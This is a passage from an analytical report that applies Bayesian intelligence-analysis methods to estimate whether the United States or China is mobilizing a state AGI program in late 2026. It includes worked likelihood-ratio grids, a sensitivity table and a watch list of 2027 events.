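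Release schedules would probably change too. Delays of a few weeks are already normal under the June 2026 framework for early government access. But if government researchers used a model for six months while ordinary customers waited, and the lab kept buying chips, supervision would be a poor explanation for the delay. Labs also delay models because of safety problems, but a lab would then have less reason to let government researchers build on the model.

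Limits on who may work on which projects would be the hardest of these signs to conceal. A lab that reserved its main training work for cleared staff would have to exclude some of its researchers, many of them foreign citizens with offers from competitors. The excluded researchers would notice the change even if nobody explained it, and those who left would not be bound by the secrecy rules of a program they had never joined.

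## Combining the signs into a judgement

One sign will rarely settle whether a government is mobilizing for AGI, because the strong signs tend to come late or stay hidden. Observers usually have to combine several weaker ones. The CIA began studying formal ways to do this in 1967. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the research, describes one in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, in which analysts only give each new report a likelihood ratio and a formula combines the ratios. He cites findings that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all of them together.

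Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a test of two ways to estimate the chance of an attack while the outcome was still unknown. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six senior CIA analysts put the chance at between 20% and 85%. Each week in September, they gave a new estimate by intuition and also rated the week's events, and the organizers used those ratings to calculate a second estimate. The Soviet Union did not attack. For five analysts, the calculated estimate had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the truth. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, it was higher.

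A single case, in which no war occurred, cannot show that the formula forecasts better. Fisk values the formula more as an accounting system, because it records why analysts disagree. For example, one analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing that September as irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

### Four explanations and a procedure

Four explanations cover most of what governments do about frontier AI:

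- **Mobilization.** The government wants AGI sooner or under its own direction.
- **Supervision or restraint.** It wants to know what the labs are doing, make their work safer or slow it down.
- **Ordinary procurement.** It is buying AI, or supporting the AI industry as it supports other industries.
- **Protection against theft.** It wants to keep the technology, and the people who understand it, away from rivals.

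A government can do all four at once, but the arithmetic needs explanations that exclude each other. If mobilization is under way at all, it is the explanation, however many chatbots the government also buys. If not, the explanation is whichever of the other three accounts for most of what the government does. The analyst then works through five steps:

1. Set a starting probability of mobilization before looking at the signs.
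2. Put signs that share a cause into one group.
3. Give each group a likelihood ratio, with a range and a written reason.
4. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios.
5. Write down which future events would change the result, and by how much.

History is a rough guide to the starting probability. The United States began three well-known crash programs between 1942 and 2026: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed. That is one every 28 years, or a 3% to 4% chance in any given year. The probability for AGI could be higher because officials pay far more attention to it than to most technologies, or lower because private companies already fund the work. A starting figure of 5% is reasonable, and anything from 2% to 15% is defensible.

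A news report should have a lower ratio than the event it describes, because the report may be false. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if the government is mobilizing and a 5% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 10. Journalists report the event 90% of the time when it happens, and wrongly report it 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a report is then 47.5% with mobilization and about 9% without, so the ratio for the report is only about 5. Zlotnick warns that analysts also judge a source's reliability by whether its story fits what they already believe.

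Intelligence agencies often teach a simpler method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then add up only the inconsistencies. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British analysts, who had to work out which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it. The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who used whatever approach they liked.

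One weakness of the method is that it doesn't require analysts to use a starting probability. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results can differ from the correct calculation when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others, as they do when mobilization has a starting probability of 5%. A grid is still useful for organizing evidence, as long as the analyst calculates the answer from the ratios.

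Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the analysts' answers. A team assessing AGI mobilization could do the same by having several people fill in the grid separately. But the tribe problem came with exact figures, which real cases lack. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a later CIA account, describes the results as less satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex problem its analysts had tried.

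### The arithmetic, and why a shared cause matters

The formula works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose an observer starts with a 5% probability that a government is mobilizing, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The observer then sees three signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely to appear if the government is mobilizing as if it is not. If the signs are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The new odds are 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%, so mobilization is now more likely than not.

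Now suppose all three signs come from one executive order on AI security. The order creates an office, the office sponsors security clearances at the labs, and the labs sign secret contracts. The order has a ratio of 3. Once the order exists, the clearances are 90% likely with mobilization and 75% likely without mobilization, so they multiply the ratio by only 1.2. The contracts are 88% likely with mobilization and 80% likely without, so they multiply it by 1.1. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 4. The new odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

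Someone who missed the connection would therefore believe in a program that probably didn't exist. A single scare can also produce several signs. The labs' cryptography discoveries of 2026 led to a research pause, proposals for clearances and an unusual silence among academics, and all three would probably have happened whether or not the government wanted AGI.

Repetition can also look like confirmation. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, studied why American intelligence wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had active nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. Its *Case Study* found that a steady run of daily briefings on one topic gave an impression of confirming evidence, even when every item came from the same source. In the 1969 test, the organizers dealt with this problem by merging the analysts' lists of events. For example, if one analyst listed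 a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed the same event as a contact between American and Soviet officials, the merged list would include it only once.

### The United States in December 2026

The grid below rates how likely each group of signs is under each explanation. "Likely" means a chance above 60%, "possible" 20% to 60%, and "unlikely" less than 20%. The last column compares mobilization with the other three explanations combined, after accounting for the groups in the rows above. The numbers are illustrative judgments.

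| Group of signs | Mobilization | Supervision | Procurement | Protection | Ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June testing order, secret framework, withdrawal of two models | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
| September renaming order, accord, Super Intelligence Force | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible | 0.9 (0.6–1.2) |
| Encryption pause and proposed clearances | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | 1.2 (0.8–2) |
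| AI on classified networks, cleared support staff, break with Anthropic | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible | 0.9 (0.7–1.3) |
| Energy determinations, data centers on federal land, Genesis Mission | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | 1.4 (1–2) |
| No public sign of a DX rating for training chips, an AGI budget line, pooled compute or cleared training teams | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) |

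The June group counts slightly against mobilization, mainly because ordinary customers got the two withdrawn models back within three weeks.

The September group is close to neutral. An intelligence chief at the head of the Force could be a sign of secret plans, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. But the Force has no legal authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Fortune reports that it also plans to consult consumers and religious organizations, which would be unusual at the start of a secret program. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may even let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards, which would be unlikely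 if the government were about to direct the labs.

The encryption pause has a ratio slightly above 1 because a small cleared team that reports to the NSA could grow into a secret program, though so far the NSA has only slowed the research. Any large military customer needs classified networks and cleared support staff, and the government lost a close relationship with a leading lab when it broke with Anthropic. Energy and land have the highest ratio in the grid. A government in a hurry to build AGI would almost certainly want more electricity and faster permits, but so would one that only wanted investment and jobs. The grid leaves out the labs' counterintelligence hiring because its ratio is so close to 1.

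The missing signs matter most. For a typical American program, a year without a convincing trace might have a ratio of about 0.2. The grid uses 0.4 because a program could be only a few months old or be housed in a lab, where it would leave fewer traces.

Multiplying the six central ratios gives about 0.44, which lowers the probability of mobilization from 5% to about 2%. Supervision or restraint best explains how the US government treated the frontier labs in 2026. The government is generally a supervisor of the labs. It is also a customer of most of them and a partner in a few areas, such as the security help the NSA offers to willing companies. In the encryption pause it came close to acting as a director, but its aim was to slow research down.

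Current US support for AI falls short of mobilization as this report uses the term. The country's leaders want to win an AI race, and its agencies are helping to build a training campus for OpenAI on and around federal land at Portsmouth. But private companies are paying for the campus, and OpenAI will decide what to train there. If any policy that made AGI arrive sooner counted as mobilization, the United States would already qualify, and the probability would be close to 100%. Tax breaks and faster building permits would also count, so the term would no longer separate an AGI program from ordinary industrial policy.

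### China in December 2026

For China, a starting probability of 10% is reasonable, because the Chinese state directs companies more readily than the American one does.

| Group of signs | Mobilization | Supervision | Procurement | Protection | Ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State funds, bank financing, national data center plan | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | 1.1 (1–1.5) |
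| Travel limits on researchers and families, reversal of the Manus sale | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely | 1.5 (1.1–2.5) |
| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | 0.8 (0.5–1.1) |
| Labs still compete and publish; no joint program visible | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) |

State funding is routine in China, so it hardly changes the odds of mobilization. The travel limits are the best evidence for it, but fear of losing researchers explains them almost as well. The chip ban counts slightly against a short crash program.

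The Chinese labs' openness and the lack of a visible joint program belong in one group, because a joint program would probably make the labs publish less. Their combined ratio is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than the American figure of 0.4 because China can hide more.

The combined ratio is about 0.8, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%. China's involvement with its leading private labs is between supervisor and partner. The state owns or finances much of the computing network and restricts where researchers can go, but there is no public evidence that it decides which models Alibaba or DeepSeek train. Protection best fits the measures of 2025 and 2026, while most of the spending is ordinary industrial policy.

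### How far the answers move

| Country and starting probability | All ratios at the low end | Central ratios | All ratios at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| United States, 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 22% |
| United States, 15% | 0.7% | 7% | 48% |
| China, 5% | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| China, 10% | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| China, 25% | 7% | 21% | 55% |

The outer columns are extreme because they require every ratio to be wrong in the same direction, though that could happen if one person chose all the ratios with the same bias. Read cautiously, the table suggests that mobilization is unlikely in both countries, with a probability that is probably below 10% in the United States and below 25% in China. Much of the difference between the countries comes from the starting probabilities, so the table does not show that China is four times as likely to be mobilizing.

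### How such judgments fail

Security officials tend to be too sure of their judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 officials from over 40 countries, mostly students at military colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgment. They were especially prone to false positives, so an official who is 90% sure that a rival has an AGI program deserves some skepticism.

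Friedman's survey tested quick intuitions, not the reports that agencies write after long discussion, and studies of real forecasts have mixed results. He cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident. Another study found that 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, a closer parallel to AGI, were overconfident at first but improved over the years. Overconfidence also seems easy to reduce, since two minutes of training significantly improved the performance of the officials Friedman surveyed.

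Even well-calibrated analysts will raise many false alarms. Starting from 5%, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 35%, so analysts who issued a warning at that point would be wrong about two times in three. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people act less on warnings about hazards that have produced many false alarms, but that openness by agencies can reduce the skepticism. A warning should therefore state its probability and recommend a response in proportion. A 35% chance is a good reason to look harder for cleared training teams, but not to start a rival program. During Operation RYaN, the KGB discouraged such measured warnings by rewarding alarming reports.

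**Drifting thresholds.** Earlier steps can make each new one seem normal. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. By then, the analyst has concluded that the large country is applying heavy pressure. Troops at the border fit that explanation almost as well as an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose the starting probabilities are 5% for mobilization, 25% for supervision, 50% for procurement and 20% for protection, and the government then restricts a lab's new model. The chance of such a restriction is 30% under mobilization, 40% under supervision, 2% under procurement and 20% under protection.

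| | First restriction | Second restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of supervision beforehand | 25% | 61% |
| Probability of mobilization beforehand | 5% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio for mobilization | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The second restriction is identical to the first, but its ratio is half as large because supervision has become the leading explanation. The lower ratio is correct, but the analyst makes a mistake if they keep stretching "supervision" until it covers everything a government might do. They can guard against this by writing down in advance what a supervising government would almost never do, such as keeping a finished model for six months so that state researchers can build on it.

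Grabo thought the best warnings usually came from analysts who reviewed weeks or months of evidence, not those who followed only the latest reports. She recommended assigning some analysts only to this kind of review. They would be more likely to notice that a step everyone now considers routine would have seemed alarming a year earlier.

Analysts can misjudge a government by assuming that it will act as their own would. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence. The party that had just come to power had promised a nuclear-armed India, but American officials assumed that it would drop the promise in office, as Western politicians often do. They also couldn't see why India would accept the economic cost of sanctions. India also carefully hid the preparations that it knew American satellites looked for. It had learned what these were partly because American diplomats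 had confronted it with evidence a few years earlier.

An American analyst who expects China to copy the Manhattan Project might miss a plan to let several labs compete and then take over the leader. A Chinese analyst might doubt that Washington would let private companies build AGI without directing them, and so see every meeting between officials and lab executives as part of a hidden program.

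**Analysts can mistake a missing sign for proof of secrecy.** Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts had found no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons program and expected no bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been much closer, and the surprise made them overcorrect. By 2002, according to the WMD Commission, some analysts treated contradictory evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding its weapons, which left them with "a theory that almost could not be disproved". For example, when Iraq said that the aluminum tubes it had bought were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, even though the tubes matched those in Iraq's ordinary rockets.

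If a sign is more likely with a program than without one, its absence must be less likely with a program than without one. A missing sign can therefore lower the probability of mobilization or leave it almost unchanged, but it can never raise it. If a government hides a sign well, the likelihood ratio for its absence gets closer to 1 but stays below it. Evidence of hiding, such as a finding that a lab had falsified its electricity bills, would be a sign in its own right.

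Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time because governments change their minds. The return of the two Anthropic models in July 2026 shows what officials wanted that summer, but it will be weaker evidence of their policy by the summer of 2027. An analyst should review the ratios assigned to older evidence every few months.

Some events influence a government's plans without revealing them. In 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warnings would stop a shipment, so they could just as well have lowered the probability of one as raised it. A naive analyst might have raised it, reasoning that such warnings were more common when missiles were on their way. Similarly, if Washington announced an AGI program, that could cause China to start one, but it would not be evidence that China already had one. For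 such cases, Zlotnick advises imagining even odds before the announcement and asking what the odds would be after it.

### Watch list

The table starts from the results above before rounding, 2.24% for the United States and 8.1% for China. The ratios are again illustrative.

| Date | Event to check | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | The main powers of the Defense Production Act lapse | 0.7 | US: 1.6% |
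| January 31, 2027 | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee recommends a government AGI program | 2 | US: 4% |
| February 1, 2027 | The president's budget request, due that day, includes a program to train frontier models for the state | 10 | US: 19% |
| February 12, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force recommends a program director, new money and pooled compute | 6 | US: 12% |
| February 12, 2027 | The Force recommends only reporting rules and audits | 0.8 | US: 1.8% |
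| March 2027 | China's legislature, at its annual session, hears plans for a single AGI program with a named head | 5 | China: 31% |
| By June 30, 2027 | The Pentagon gives a DX rating to chips for a training site | 15 | US: 26% |
| By June 30, 2027 | A lab's main training team needs security clearances | 12 | US: 22% |
| By June 30, 2027 | At least three competing Chinese labs stop publishing weights and methods within a month of each other | 4 | China: 26% |
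| By June 30, 2027 | Leading engineers from rival Chinese labs move to one state institute | 10 | China: 47% |

The committee's report, the budget request and the Force's recommendations will not be fully independent evidence, because overlapping groups of officials will work on them. If all three called for an AGI program, a combined ratio of about 15 would be more realistic than the 120 produced by multiplying their separate ratios. That gives a probability of 26% rather than 73%. The probability should rise much further only when Congress provides the money or a lab gives up control of its chips.
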